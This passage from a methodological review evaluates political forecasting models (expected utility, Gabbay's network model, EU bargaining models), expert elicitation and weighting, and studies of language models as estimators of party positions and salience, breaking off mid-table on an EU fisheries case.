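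The agency's country and issue specialists supplied the numbers. Feder thought this made the model practical for intelligence work, because it required no data beyond what the specialists already knew. He also thought the procedure helped them avoid assuming that the future would resemble the past. Analysts could change an input to see how the forecast responded, and could then watch for changes in the inputs that mattered most.

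Bueno de Mesquita combines Feder's examples with others to list eighteen questions to which forecasters applied the model. They include:

- what policy Egypt would adopt towards Israel
- what the Philippines would do about US military bases
- whether a dispute over indexing wages to prices would bring down the Italian government
- when Brazil would hold its presidential election
- who would succeed Khomeini
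- whether the Soviet coup would succeed

Several of these questions had uncertain answers at the time. But the list does not include the forecasts, and the CIA has not declassified the dates when its analysts asked the questions. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an analyst asked about the Italian government a year before the crisis or a week before the vote.

### What the 90 percent counts

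Feder compared the model's forecasts with those of the specialists who had supplied its inputs. He called a forecast "on target" if it came near the outcome and a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right. Bueno de Mesquita reports the results as follows.

| Forecaster | Right direction | Bull's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Specialists | about 90% | about 30% |

The 90 percent figure therefore comes from the looser of two measures, and the specialists matched it without the model. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, concluded in 2002 that the model and the experts did equally well. Bueno de Mesquita objects that Green left out the bull's eyes, the stricter measure, on which the model scored 60 percent and the specialists 30 percent. The objection is fair, but it changes the claim, because the evidence that the model has an advantage is then the gap in bull's eyes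 and not the 90 percent figure.

The comparison's one strength is that both forecasts drew on the same knowledge, because the specialists supplied the inputs. A difference between the forecasts should therefore come from how they were made.

The bull's-eye measure, however, favours a method that always produces a number. A specialist who writes that a government will probably tighten its policy can be right about the direction but cannot hit an exact point. If the specialists' forecasts were ordinary prose, part of the gap reflects how they wrote rather than how well they judged. The comparison would have been fairer if they had marked their forecasts on the same issue scale.

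Feder also found that when the model and the specialists disagreed, the model was right. If both predicted the direction of policy correctly about equally often, most of these disagreements must have been about how far policy would move rather than in which direction.

Bueno de Mesquita describes the model's advantage as a smaller spread of errors, but bull's-eye rates alone do not establish this. A model could be exactly right in 60 cases out of 100 and miss by 20 points in the rest, while a specialist is exactly right in 30 and misses by 5 points in the rest. The model would have twice as many bull's eyes, but its average error would be 8 points, compared with 3.5 for the specialist.

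### A second source that relies on the first

Supporters of the model often cite *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, by James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett (1996), alongside Feder. In this article, published in a peer-reviewed journal, Ray and Russett answered critics who said the study of international relations had failed because it did not predict the end of the Cold War. They presented Bueno de Mesquita's model as one of three lines of research that could support accurate prediction.

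In their notes, Ray and Russett cite Feder for the model's use in intelligence work. They state that Decision Insights, the company Bueno de Mesquita had co-founded, produced most of the forecasts, and they attribute one statement to a telephone conversation with the chairman of a consulting organisation. They also report that a graduate student rebuilt the software behind an earlier study of Hong Kong, which is evidence about the code but not about its accuracy. Citing them alongside Feder therefore does not give two independent measurements of a hit rate.

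The notes also show that some forecasts are better documented than others. An article forecasting whether the two Koreas would join the United Nations appeared only after the vote, but the journal's editor stated on the article's first page that he had accepted it beforehand, so readers can trust that it was written before the vote. The forecast for the Soviet coup of August 1991 is in a company assessment dated 19 August, the day the coup began. Forecasts for private clients are even harder to check, and a company has little reason to publicise the ones it got wrong.

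### What a simple rule would have scored

In a 2009 review, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for long-running tests of expert political forecasts, called the model's record impressive but raised three objections. A 90 percent hit rate is no achievement if the questions are easy, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix. A forecaster who always predicts war will catch every war but also raise many false alarms. Beating individual experts proves little, because the average of several experts' forecasts usually beats them too.

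Feder's comparison, as Bueno de Mesquita reports it, included no such baselines. Always predicting no change could have done well. In *The Limits of Prediction*, the American intelligence analyst Bobby W. (2019) explains that analysts are often right when they extend existing trends over short periods, but do little better than chance when they forecast a break from those trends. He cites a panel that the CIA's director formed in 1983 to study judgements made before major surprises. The panel blamed the worst errors on a "prejudice toward continuity".

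Suppose that existing policy survives in 85 of 100 disputes. Predicting no change every time would be right 85 percent of the time, only five points below the model's figure. A forecaster with 90 correct answers might have predicted ten of the fifteen changes and raised five false alarms, or predicted only five of the changes and raised no false alarms. The hit rate does not distinguish between these very different abilities.

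Bueno de Mesquita's own test of a no-change rule shows how hard it can be to beat. He ran the Predictioneer's Game, his later model, on democracy scores for about 100 countries, with inputs from 1980 and each bargaining round standing for one year. Influence came from the size of each economy, and salience from the estimated risk that the leader would lose power. The rule simply repeated each country's 1980 score. On a scale of 100 points, the errors were:

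| Period | Model, mean | No change, mean | Model, median | No change, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 10 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 | 12 | 15 |

For ten years the rule had half the model's average error. After that the model was more accurate, because many countries became more democratic and the rule could not predict this. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the model predicted the changes too early but would have been useful for long-term planning. For policymakers who ask about the next six months, however, the rule was more accurate.

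He did this test in 2010, when he knew what had happened. Using only 1980 data keeps later information out of the inputs, but that information could still have influenced the choice of how to measure salience or how many years one round represents.

### The defenders' answer

Bueno de Mesquita agrees with Tetlock that a model should be compared with other methods, not only with experts. He says that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed publications, most of them accepted or printed before the outcomes were known, and that Tetlock overlooked them. He also defends the comparison with experts because governments still rely on expert judgement, so improving on it has practical value.

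He again uses the democracy data to answer the charge of false alarms. He asked whether the regime in each of 98 countries would change at all between 1980 and 2008. The model was correct for 90 countries, with six false alarms and two missed changes. Predicting change for every country would have been correct for 72. The model clearly improves on that simple rule, although this test was also run after the fact.

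In a chapter of the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis*, he argues that game theory can help predict the sudden breaks that trend-based forecasts miss. As conditions gradually worsen, actors may keep to one strategy until a threshold makes another more attractive. His example is the Soviet Union, whose economy declined for years without threatening the leadership. Then a small further decline left too few resources to sustain the system, and the result looked from outside like a sudden break.

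This is a good reason to build such models. To show that the models succeed, a forecaster needs a list of all the forecasts, including those that failed, with their outcomes and the score of a simple rule for comparison. *Judging Judgment* names many published forecasts but does not give that full record for the older model.

### Three forecasts on Iran's nuclear programme

*An Application of Expected Utility Modeling and Game Theory in IR* (Özdamar 2019) reports a smaller set of forecasts that is easier to examine. Özgür Özdamar made these three forecasts about Iran's plans to enrich uranium with Bueno de Mesquita's software while working on his doctorate. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. For each forecast, a different specialist defined the issue scale and supplied the inputs, and a second specialist then coded the case independently. Encouragingly,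 the forecasts did not change with the second set of numbers.

Özdamar notes that the model gives no dates and that analysts usually treat a forecast as valid for six months.

| Data | Forecast | Meaning of that point | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 100 | Iran continues developing technology usable for weapons | In January 2006 Iran announced that it would restart its programme |
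| September 2006 | 30 | No enrichment; diplomacy and targeted UN sanctions | In December 2006 the Security Council imposed targeted sanctions; Iran kept enriching |
| March 2007 | 10 | No enrichment; diplomacy first, military strikes if it fails | Six months later Iran was still enriching and nobody had attacked its facilities |

The 2005 forecast is the clearest success. Actors holding 55 percent of total capability, including the United States and Russia, supported a plan to enrich Iran's uranium in Russia. Those at or near Iran's position held 42 percent. The capability-weighted median would have been in the first group, but the model predicted that Iran would get its way. But whether to enrich was Iran's own decision, and all the Iranian actors wanted to continue. A simpler forecast, that Iran would do what its leaders agreed on, gives the same answer.

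That problem affects all three forecasts. A bargaining model assumes that one decision will bind everybody, but none did here. The Security Council could impose sanctions and Iran could ignore them. Point 30 on the 2006 scale combines a goal (no enrichment) with a method (targeted sanctions). Özdamar counts the forecast as accurate because the Council imposed targeted sanctions, but it would be a miss if scored on the goal.

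The weighted median would also have produced the 2006 forecast. Özdamar's table gives figures for ten actors outside Iran, whose effective power totals 467.5 (with salience as a fraction of 1). Israel and the United States, at positions 0 and 15, hold 161.5 of that total. Adding the European Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency, both at 30, brings the sum to 307, well over half. Including Iran's factions, at 55 and above, leaves the median at 30 unless their combined effective power exceeds 146.5. In the following year's data, their combined power was 82.

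For March 2007 the inputs are complete, and the methods disagree:

- The expected utility model gives 10, the US position.
- The weighted median is 20, the European position, which allowed Iran very limited nuclear technology and ruled out force.
- The weighted mean is 34, between Russia at 30 and China at 40, both of which accepted peaceful nuclear technology.

Nothing that happened in the next six months supported 10 over the others. Özdamar argues that later events supported the forecast, since the United States and other powers reached agreements with Iran in 2013 and 2015. Those agreements came six to eight years later, far outside his own limit. The 2015 agreement also let Iran continue enriching at a low level under inspection, which is closer to 20 or 30 than to 10. The United States left that agreement in 2018.

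Some of the 2007 analysis is easier to score. In the simulation, no Iranian actor moved, while Russia, China and the European Union all moved to the United States' position of 10. The forecast that Iran would not give way was correct for the period. Russia and China did vote for sanctions, but they had begun doing so in December 2006, so the forecast extended a trend already visible.

Özdamar also concludes from the three analyses that Iran steadily lost international support. The Security Council votes support this, but the positions are weaker evidence than they seem, because part of the apparent shift comes from redefining the scale. The United States stood at 70 in the first analysis and at 15 in the second. In 2005, point 70 meant enriching Iran's uranium in Russia, and in 2006 it meant continuing the programme with possible concessions.

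### What the scenario runs reveal

Özdamar then changed actors' positions in more than thirty further runs, using the March 2007 data, to see which governments mattered most. He reports fifteen. Moving Russia or China towards Iran produced these forecasts, compared with the original 10:

| Change | New forecast |
|---|---|
| Russia to 60 | 40 |
| Russia to 70 | 88 |
| Russia to 80 | 67 |
| China to 70 | 10 |
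| China to 80 | 77 |
| Russia and China to 55 | 90 |
| Russia and China to 75 | 77 |

Özdamar concludes that Russian and Chinese support was vital to restraining Iran's programme. That is plausible, but the forecasts are erratic. When China moves ten more points, the forecast rises by 67. A threshold of the kind Bueno de Mesquita describes could explain that jump. It is harder to see why Russia should help Iran less at 80 than at 70, or why the two countries together should help it more at 55 than at 75. The weighted median stays at 20 in all seven runs, and the weighted mean rises by only about 1.3 for every ten points that Russia moves.

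The Iranian scenarios are just as puzzling. Taken literally, they imply that a compromise helps Iran if Khamenei makes it alone, but not if all five Iranian actors make it. The forecast rises from 10 to 29, which is better for Iran, when only Khamenei moves to 50, but it stays at 10 when all five do.

The software also describes each relationship in words, which need careful reading too. For Khamenei and the United States, the entry is "compel" with a plus sign. Özdamar takes this to mean that Khamenei must give in, but in his own key a plus sign means that the rival, here the United States, gives in. Because the program's code is private, he could not examine it to settle such questions.

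### Senturion

Kugler, who had co-founded Policon, later helped write a report on Senturion, a forecasting program that belongs to the same family and that the US National Defense University used. The report, *Senturion* (Abdollahian, Baranick and colleagues, 2006), explains the program's method and describes three applications. Özdamar lists the report among uses of the expected utility model and gives its subject as the future of Iraqi and Palestinian leadership.

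The report says the teams briefed senior officials "well in advance of events" and that the forecasts "tracked well with reality", often with results that conventional analysis would not have suggested. Advance briefings are better evidence than forecasts reconstructed afterwards, but these briefings were private, and "tracked well" does not measure how far off the forecasts were. An independent score would have been especially useful because the first author was also chief operating officer of Sentia Group, a company that sold this kind of analysis.

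Iraq shows why the choice of measure matters. The day after the January 2005 election, anyone could tell that it had been held, but not whether the new government would gain acceptance. In *The Uncertainties Of Iraq*, a news analysis written that day, Sieff (2005) noted the impressive turnout but asked what the voters had actually said. A forecast about changing attitudes needs someone, ideally not the forecaster, to decide beforehand how to measure them.

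Bueno de Mesquita was more open in his 2009 book, *The Predictioneer's Game*, where readers could see his forecasts before the events. He forecast relations between Iran and Iraq up to early 2012 and made the forecasts depend on how many troops the United States would keep in the region. The United States could follow only one troop policy, so events could test only the forecast for that policy.

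## Afghan political elites: turning expert judgement into numbers

The forecasts on car emissions and Iran used numbers from specialists, but their authors explain little about how the specialists arrived at them. Michael Gabbay, a research scientist at the University of Washington, documents this step in *Modeling Decision-Making Outcomes in Political Elite Networks* (2013), a study of Afghan leaders. In the spring of 2011 he surveyed analysts of Afghan politics. That autumn he used their answers to simulate debates among politicians allied with President Hamid Karzai and, separately, among the insurgents fighting them. The main issue was how much political power the insurgents should have.

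### The survey

Gabbay chose ten government figures and six insurgent ones. Each needed a following, such as a tribe, a militia or an ethnic party, that was more loyal to him than to the wider group. Two of the insurgent actors represented groups of people, the leaders of the Haqqani network and the core leadership of al-Qaida. Gabbay suggests a limit of about twenty actors, because analysts can spare only a few hours and rarely know more people in enough detail.

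Six academics, think-tank scholars and independent consultants judged the figures in the government, according to a 2012 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The method's full questionnaire has six parts.

| What the analyst estimates | Scale | Use in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Each actor's agreement with a list of statements | 1 to 5 | Position, and openness to other positions |
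| Each actor's direct influence on each of the others | 0 to 4 | Strength of ties, and commitment to a position |
| Each actor's status, or power within the group | 1 to 10 | Weight in a majority or consensus decision |
| How far each actor puts the group before his own views | 0 to 1 | Overall strength of group pressure |
| How the group decides | Leader, weighted majority or consensus | Turning final positions into a policy |
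| The analyst's own knowledge of each actor | 1 to 4 | Optional weights for combining analysts |

The government survey had 37 statements. One was that the insurgents could legitimately become a political party if they disarmed, and another was that the state should defeat them rather than negotiate. For ten actors, the first two parts alone require 370 attitude scores and 90 influence scores. Each pair needs two influence scores because the two men may not influence each other equally.

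Bueno de Mesquita's method asks experts to place actors directly on an issue scale. Gabbay doubted that experts are good at converting a range of policies into a mathematical line, so he asked them about concrete statements and built the line himself. He reversed the scores for statements hostile to the insurgents, converted all scores to a scale from −2 to +2, and averaged them. Suppose an actor agrees that disarmed insurgents could form a party (+1), strongly opposes a coalition with them (−2), and agrees that the state must defeat them (+1, reversed to −1). His position is then −0.67. The modeller still shapes the result, because he chooses the statements and weights them equally.

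### What disagreement among the analysts became

Gabbay averaged the analysts' answers into a "composite analyst". The analysts answered separately, so none could pressure another into agreeing. A modeller can also run the simulation on each analyst's answers and compare the results to see whether disagreements between analysts affect the forecast.

More questionably, he also used the disagreement to set each actor's latitude of acceptance, meaning how far another person's view can be from the actor's own and still influence him strongly. He set it to the standard deviation of the analysts' estimates of that actor's position. He reasoned that analysts disagree about people whose views really are ambiguous, and that such people are easier to persuade. But analysts also disagree about people they know little about, so a secretive hardliner could enter the simulation as open-minded just because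 six outsiders made different guesses about him.

### A network and a nonlinear rule

The models in earlier sections give each actor one capability score, which counts equally against every opponent. Gabbay's model gives each actor a separate influence on every other actor, so a powerful man has little effect on a rival who never speaks to him, and a minor figure can matter a great deal if the leader trusts him. The model represents persuasion and group pressure rather than threats, and it has no separate measure of salience.

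The equation gives the rate at which actor *i*'s position, *x*ᵢ, changes over time:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −*γ*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *κ*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) exp[−(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)² / 2*λ*ᵢ²]

The first term pulls the actor back towards *μ*ᵢ, the position he held before the debate. The pull grows with his distance from that position and with his commitment, *γ*ᵢ. The second term adds up the pulls from everyone else. Actor *j*'s pull depends on his influence on *i*, *κ*ᵢⱼ, and on the distance between their positions. The exponential factor weakens this pull when that distance is large compared with *i*'s latitude of acceptance, *λ*ᵢ, so the pull grows with disagreement up to one latitude and then shrinks. At three latitudes it is about a twentieth of its maximum.

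This makes the rule nonlinear, and small differences can have large effects. In an invented example, two actors each have a commitment of 1, a latitude of 0.2 and an influence of 2 on the other. If they start 0.58 apart, they end 0.14 apart, close to agreement, but if they start 0.60 apart, they end 0.55 apart, in deadlock. Without the exponential factor, they would end about 0.12 apart in both cases.

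The result is also sensitive to the latitude. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 would turn the deadlock into near-agreement, but a standard deviation estimated from six analysts has a typical sampling error of about 30 percent. Gabbay recommends rerunning the simulation across a range of values for any uncertain input, which is essential for the latitude.

Once the positions settle, a decision rule turns them into a policy. Under leader choice, the leader's final position becomes the policy. Under a weighted majority, the policy with the most support wins. Each actor's support is weighted by status and declines with the policy's distance from the actor's position. Consensus requires everyone's support, and the status quo continues if no policy has it. Gabbay counts actors as dissenters if their distance from the chosen policy exceeds their own latitude.

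In this equation, debate cannot push the group beyond its most extreme opening position. Real discussion among like-minded people tends to make groups more extreme, so Gabbay (2020), in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, developed a different model to represent this effect. Accepting a message in this model can shift a person's opinion and make them more certain. He tested the model on groups of three people who held discussions online.

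### What the simulation showed

With Karzai as the deciding leader, the government group settled on letting insurgents take part in politics once they had disarmed. Three leaders from other ethnic groups dissented because they wanted a harder line, and one of Karzai's fellow Pashtuns because he wanted a softer one. Further runs showed that consensus was extremely hard to reach. If Karzai moved far in either direction, he risked losing the Pashtuns or the non-Pashtuns.

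The insurgents united behind seizing the central state, the option preferred by the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. Only Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, who had weak ties to the others, still preferred a role as an armed party. No concession by Omar's former deputy, Mullah Baradar, was enough to persuade Omar to accept an armed party role. Gabbay concluded that the Taliban's approaches to the United States in late 2011 and early 2012 did not reflect a sincere wish for peace with the Afghan government.

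That conclusion has held up fairly well. The Taliban signed an agreement with the United States in 2020 without the Afghan government. They took Kabul in August 2021 (CTC Sentinel, *One Year After the Taliban Takeover*, 2022). Hekmatyar made a separate peace with the government in 2016. But Omar died in 2013, and a forecast with no time limit gets easier to confirm as the years pass. The analysts had also already rated Omar as hawkish, so under leader choice the simulation added only that his colleagues would not change his mind.

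Some of Gabbay's most interesting findings came from the survey alone, without the equation. He plotted the government figures by position and status, with lines showing their ties. In the plot, Burhanuddin Rabbani, who headed the council for peace talks, was the least hawkish of the non-Pashtuns and had strong ties with both Karzai and most of the other non-Pashtuns. A suicide bomber killed Rabbani in September 2011, and Gabbay argued that the Taliban chose him to split the government along ethnic lines. The analysts had answered the survey before the killing, so it could not have influenced their scores, but Gabbay came up with his explanation afterwards.

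When the modeller fixed the non-Pashtun dissenters at their hard line to represent their anger at the killing, the simulated Karzai moved to refusing the insurgents any power. The real Karzai did harden his stance after the killing, but he soon moved back toward his earlier position.

### Asking for estimates

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from people who know a case. The analyst first sets the issue scale by describing the outcome at each of several points. These descriptions are written before anyone scores an actor, and they stay fixed if the exercise is repeated. The analyst then lists the actors, and can check each one by asking whether the outcome could change if that actor vanished.

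The expert then estimates all the positions, all the saliences and all the capabilities in three separate rounds. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a thought experiment so that each question refers to something observable in principle. For a position, the expert might consider what the actor would write if it could draft the decision alone. For salience, the expert might consider whether the actor's leader would still attend the talks if a crisis broke out elsewhere, and for capability, whether two actors could block a third if they used everything they had.

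Separate rounds help prevent double counting. Suppose a ministry has a capability of 80 but a salience of 0.2, so its effective power is 16. An expert who has rarely seen the ministry use its influence may mark its capability down to 40. Multiplying by salience then counts the same inactivity a second time, and effective power falls to 8.

Each estimate should be a range. Cooke and colleagues ask for three numbers: a median, a low value with a 5 percent chance that the truth lies below it, and a high value with a 5 percent chance that the truth lies above it. A modeller can then run the simulation many times with values drawn from the ranges. Ranges also improve the central estimate. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but pooling their full ranges into one distribution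 gave a median close to 200. A few very high guesses can raise an average a lot but have less effect on the median of a pooled distribution.

The pooling must combine the experts' probabilities rather than average the endpoints of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that neither expert believes.

### Equal weights or performance weights

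The simplest way to combine experts' judgements is to weight them equally. Roger Cooke's alternative, the Classical Model, first tests the experts on questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts score well for statistical accuracy if the true values fall inside and outside their stated ranges about as often as their probabilities imply, and for informativeness if those ranges are narrow. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight, and sometimes one expert receives all the weight.

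Cooke and colleagues compared the methods on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. Their benchmark, the plain average of the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times that of equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of performance-weighted ones. Equal weighting therefore cut the error by 32 percent, and performance weighting cut it by 39 percent, not the 65 percent they report. For point estimates, most of the gain came from collecting ranges and pooling them as full distributions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by about 12 percent.

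These figures come from the same questions that set the weights. In a stricter test, the researchers set the weights on 80 percent of each study's questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while statistical accuracy was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights). The advantage was small in studies where even the best expert was not very accurate.

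Supporters of equal weights can argue that an expert's test score may be luck. To check this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times and measured how much the shuffled "experts" differed. If differences in skill were random, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The team estimates that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, and in those studies nothing is lost by weighting experts equally.

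Cooke is defending a method he invented, but the evidence that experts differ in skill is strong. It is less certain that the method suits bargaining inputs. An analyst can test Afghanistan specialists on election results or past votes, but no one can look up Karzai's true capability, and a specialist who does well on the test may still estimate capability poorly. Writing good test questions also takes time and thorough knowledge of the subject. For a panel of six, equal weights on full ranges are a reasonable default. Gabbay's option of weighting analysts by their own confidence is harder to justify, since about three-quarters of the experts in Cooke's data failed a standard test of how well they judged their own uncertainty.

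### Errors that averaging does not remove

Experts may record an actor's public statements when the model requires its actual preferences. Gabbay told his analysts to score private beliefs where these seemed to differ from public statements. His separate analysis of the leaders' rhetoric correlated well with the survey on the major issues, so public statements are often a fair guide. The exceptions matter most in bargaining, because actors have a reason to exaggerate their demands. Asking experts for the public and private positions separately at least shows where they differ.

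Capability is hard to judge without looking at who has won before. But past success may reflect luck, which Barry distinguished from power. If the expert gives an actor a high score because of lucky wins, the simulation will forecast that the actor wins again only because the score assumed it. Asking about the actor's resources directly is safer, but careful people can still reach different answers, as they did in the two sets of influence scores for the Paris climate talks.

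An expert's general theory can also shape every number. An analyst who sees Afghan politics as ethnic will tend to give members of the same group similar positions, strong ties to one another and weak ties to outsiders. The simulation will then show an ethnic split. Averaging six analysts' numbers does not help if all six share the theory. Adding a second specialist, like those who recoded Özdamar's Iranian cases, helps only if that person thinks differently. Having different experts supply positions and influence makes it harder for one theory to determine both. The size of the errors is disputed for the European Union data, which researchers collected by interviewing officials and others close to the negotiations.

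### Language models as estimators

Surveys are slow and expensive, and since 2025 several researchers have tested whether language models can supply some of the numbers. The models have done best at estimating positions. In *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025) had three models summarise 235 party manifestos in 21 languages and score the summaries on six issues. They averaged up to 18 scores for each position and compared the result with the average judgement of country specialists. On most issues the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. Two halves of the same expert panel typically correlate at about 0.90, so there was little room for improvement.

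The models did worse on decentralisation. Almost every manifesto favours it, but the experts placed parties across the whole scale, evidently because they knew which ones did not mean it. The models had read the manifestos correctly, but the manifestos did not reflect the parties' real positions. This failure also suggests that the models were not just reproducing published expert scores, since then they should have matched the experts on decentralisation too.

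In the survey comparison, the models' estimates came closer to the experts' average than those of the Manifesto Project, a long-running effort in which trained coders label manifestos by hand. Benoit and colleagues say in a 2026 summary of the study that models locate positions "better than experts", but the comparison cannot show this because it treats the experts' average as the correct answer.

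Salience is harder to measure. Benoit and Laver (2026), in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, asked a model to read 246 manifestos and divide a fixed total of importance among the same six issues. The fixed total reflects the idea that attention to one issue leaves less for the others. The correlation with expert ratings averaged 0.48, ranging from about 0.7 for immigration and the environment to only 0.08 for social policy. They also report an average of 0.63 after rescaling the experts' ratings to a fixed total, but the six correlations behind that average appear elsewhere in their article as the agreement between experts and hand-coded manifestos. At least one of the labels must be wrong, so 0.48 is the safer figure.

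The sources are part of the difficulty. Manifestos devote more space to economic and social policy than the experts thought those subjects deserved. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) compares manifestos with newspaper coverage of 111 election campaigns. The two sources gave largely similar party positions but differed significantly on issue salience.

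Those studies gave the models a text to read or compared human codings of texts. An analyst in a hurry might instead question a model without giving it a text. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, tried this for the ideology of European parties, and the answers tracked expert surveys closely. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, tested seven models on salience for eight Japanese and South Korean parties. Asked which of four parties stressed an issue most, the models were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for always naming the same party. When they placed a single party on a four-level scale of emphasis, they were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for always giving the lowest level. They usually placed parties too high. The correct answers were shares of manifesto text, which differ from salience in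 a negotiation, and the seven models did not include the strongest available by late 2026. Even so, a bargaining simulation multiplies by salience, so it needs the level and not just a correct ranking.

*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) offers the closest parallel to Gabbay's problem, because many Middle Eastern parties, like Afghan power brokers, publish no manifesto. Gara had nine models score 80 parties on up to sixteen scales running from −10 to +10. The models agreed closely, typically differing by about two points, but they learned from overlapping texts and so may share the same mistakes. When one model scored the parties again from cited documents, its scores moved by an average of 3.7 points, more than the usual difference between models. No human panel has yet checked the results.

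One of Gara's cases shows how an average can mislead. Asked whether the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham supported the regime, five models answered −9 or −10 and four answered about +8. All nine correctly identified the group as having overthrown the old government and formed the new one, but the negative scores treated the old government as the regime and the positive scores treated the new one as the regime. The average, about −2, is not close to any of the answers. The remedy is to rewrite the question so that it specifies which government is meant.

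Disagreement between models can at least show which cases most need experts' attention. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another on 93 percent of the texts that models coded alike, but on only 60 percent of those that models coded differently. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using models for a first pass and having people decide the contested cases. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) suggests also using models when shocks disrupt the usual surveys. A model whose training ended before such an event cannot be influenced by the outcome, whereas an expert asked afterwards can. All of this work concerns positions, salience or the coding of texts. Estimates of capability and of one leader's influence on another, which made up 90 of the answers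 Gabbay needed from each analyst, still depend on people who know the case.

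## European Union legislation: a contest between simple and elaborate models

The cases so far each tested one model on a few decisions. The project Decision-making in the European Union tested rival models on dozens of proposed laws. Its researchers collected expert estimates, ran every model on the same estimates, and compared the forecasts with the laws the Union adopted. A simple average did best, and researchers have disagreed since about what that proves.

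### How the researchers built the data

The European Commission proposes Union laws, and the Council of Ministers, in which every member government has a seat, adopts them. Some decisions need every government's consent, while others need a qualified majority, which at the time meant about five-sevenths of the votes. Larger countries had more votes. The European Parliament could only give an opinion under the consultation procedure, but under codecision a law also needed its agreement.

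*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process* (Arregui Moreno, 2006) describes how the team chose 66 Commission proposals under negotiation in 1999 and 2000. Each fell under consultation or codecision, was recent enough for the people involved to remember, and had caused some controversy. The sample therefore leaves out routine laws on which everyone agreed. It also contains only proposals that ended in a decision, as Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén acknowledge in *Evidence with insight*, so it may make the Union look more consensual than it is.

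The researchers then interviewed experts, many of whom had taken part in the negotiations for the Commission, the Parliament or a government, as Slapin notes in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*. The experts identified the most disputed points, which gave 162 issues. For each issue, they put the most extreme demands at 0 and 100 on a scale and placed the other demands and the final outcome according to political distance. The actors were the fifteen member governments, the Commission and the Parliament. An actor's position was the outcome it favoured most just after the Commission introduced the proposal. Salience also ran from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 meant that an actor would argue its case but would not use its power to force the point.

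The experts disagreed widely about capability, scoring Luxembourg anywhere from 0 to 95 on a 100-point scale and Austria from 0 to 80 (Golub 2020, *Power in the European Union*). Most tests therefore use the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often an actor's votes would turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Every government has the same score under unanimity, but France scores nearly five times as much as Luxembourg under a qualified majority with consultation. The index leaves out skill, money and expertise, but it gave somewhat better forecasts than the experts' scores did. Arregui Moreno tried three sets of capability scores and reports the main results for the one that worked best, which makes all the models look slightly more accurate than they are.

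Researchers later extended the data to 125 proposals, about half of them from after the Union's enlargement in 2004.

### What the rival models assume

The weighted mean, or compromise model, was among the simplest models. In the exchange model, pairs of actors trade concessions on different issues within the same proposal. The challenge model is the project's name for Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model, in which actors coerce one another. The challenge model typically ran for about three rounds.

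Procedural models start from the legal rules and emphasize who may make a proposal, whose consent it needs, and the status quo, meaning the policy that continues if no law passes. Suppose the status quo is 0, the Commission wants 80, and the government with the deciding vote wants 30. That government will accept anything closer to 30 than the status quo is. The Commission therefore proposes 60, which is as far from 30 as 0 is, so the government has no reason to refuse.

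The Nash bargaining solution also takes the status quo into account but shares the gains differently. With squared losses, an outcome of *p* is worth 30² − (*p* − 30)², or *p*(60 − *p*), more to the government than the status quo. Its extra value to the Commission is *p*(160 − *p*). The product of the two gains is largest at about 38. If the two actors have equal weight, the forecasts are:

| Rule | Forecast |
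|---|---|
| Nash solution, with the status quo if talks fail | 38 |
| Mean | 55 |
| Procedural model, with the status quo if talks fail | 60 |
| Procedural model, with failure much worse than the status quo | 80 |

In the last row, the government dreads failure so much that it will accept anything the Commission proposes.

The project's researchers also tested mixed models, which begin with bargaining and finish with a vote under the formal rules.

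### One law, three forecasts

A proposal on subsidies for fishing fleets shows how far forecasts from the same inputs can diverge. The Union was paying for new boats, which catch more fish, while trying to limit catches. In December 1998 the Commission proposed requiring owners to scrap more old tonnage for each new boat, and requiring governments to meet fleet targets before they could receive subsidies.

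On the scrapping issue, 0 on the scale represented the existing rule of scrapping 100 old tonnes for every 100 new ones, which most governments wanted to keep. The United Kingdom, at 100, wanted 150 to 180 tonnes. The Commission wanted 130 tonnes, and the expert placed it at 90. If the scale had measured only tonnage, with 165 tonnes at the top, the Commission would have been at only 46 and the weighted mean would have been lower. An expert's judgment of political distance can therefore change a forecast substantially.

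| | Scrapping rule | Link to fleet targets |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 70 |
| Weighted mean | 36 | 68 |
| Exchange model | 21 | 86 |
| Challenge model | 64 | 65 |

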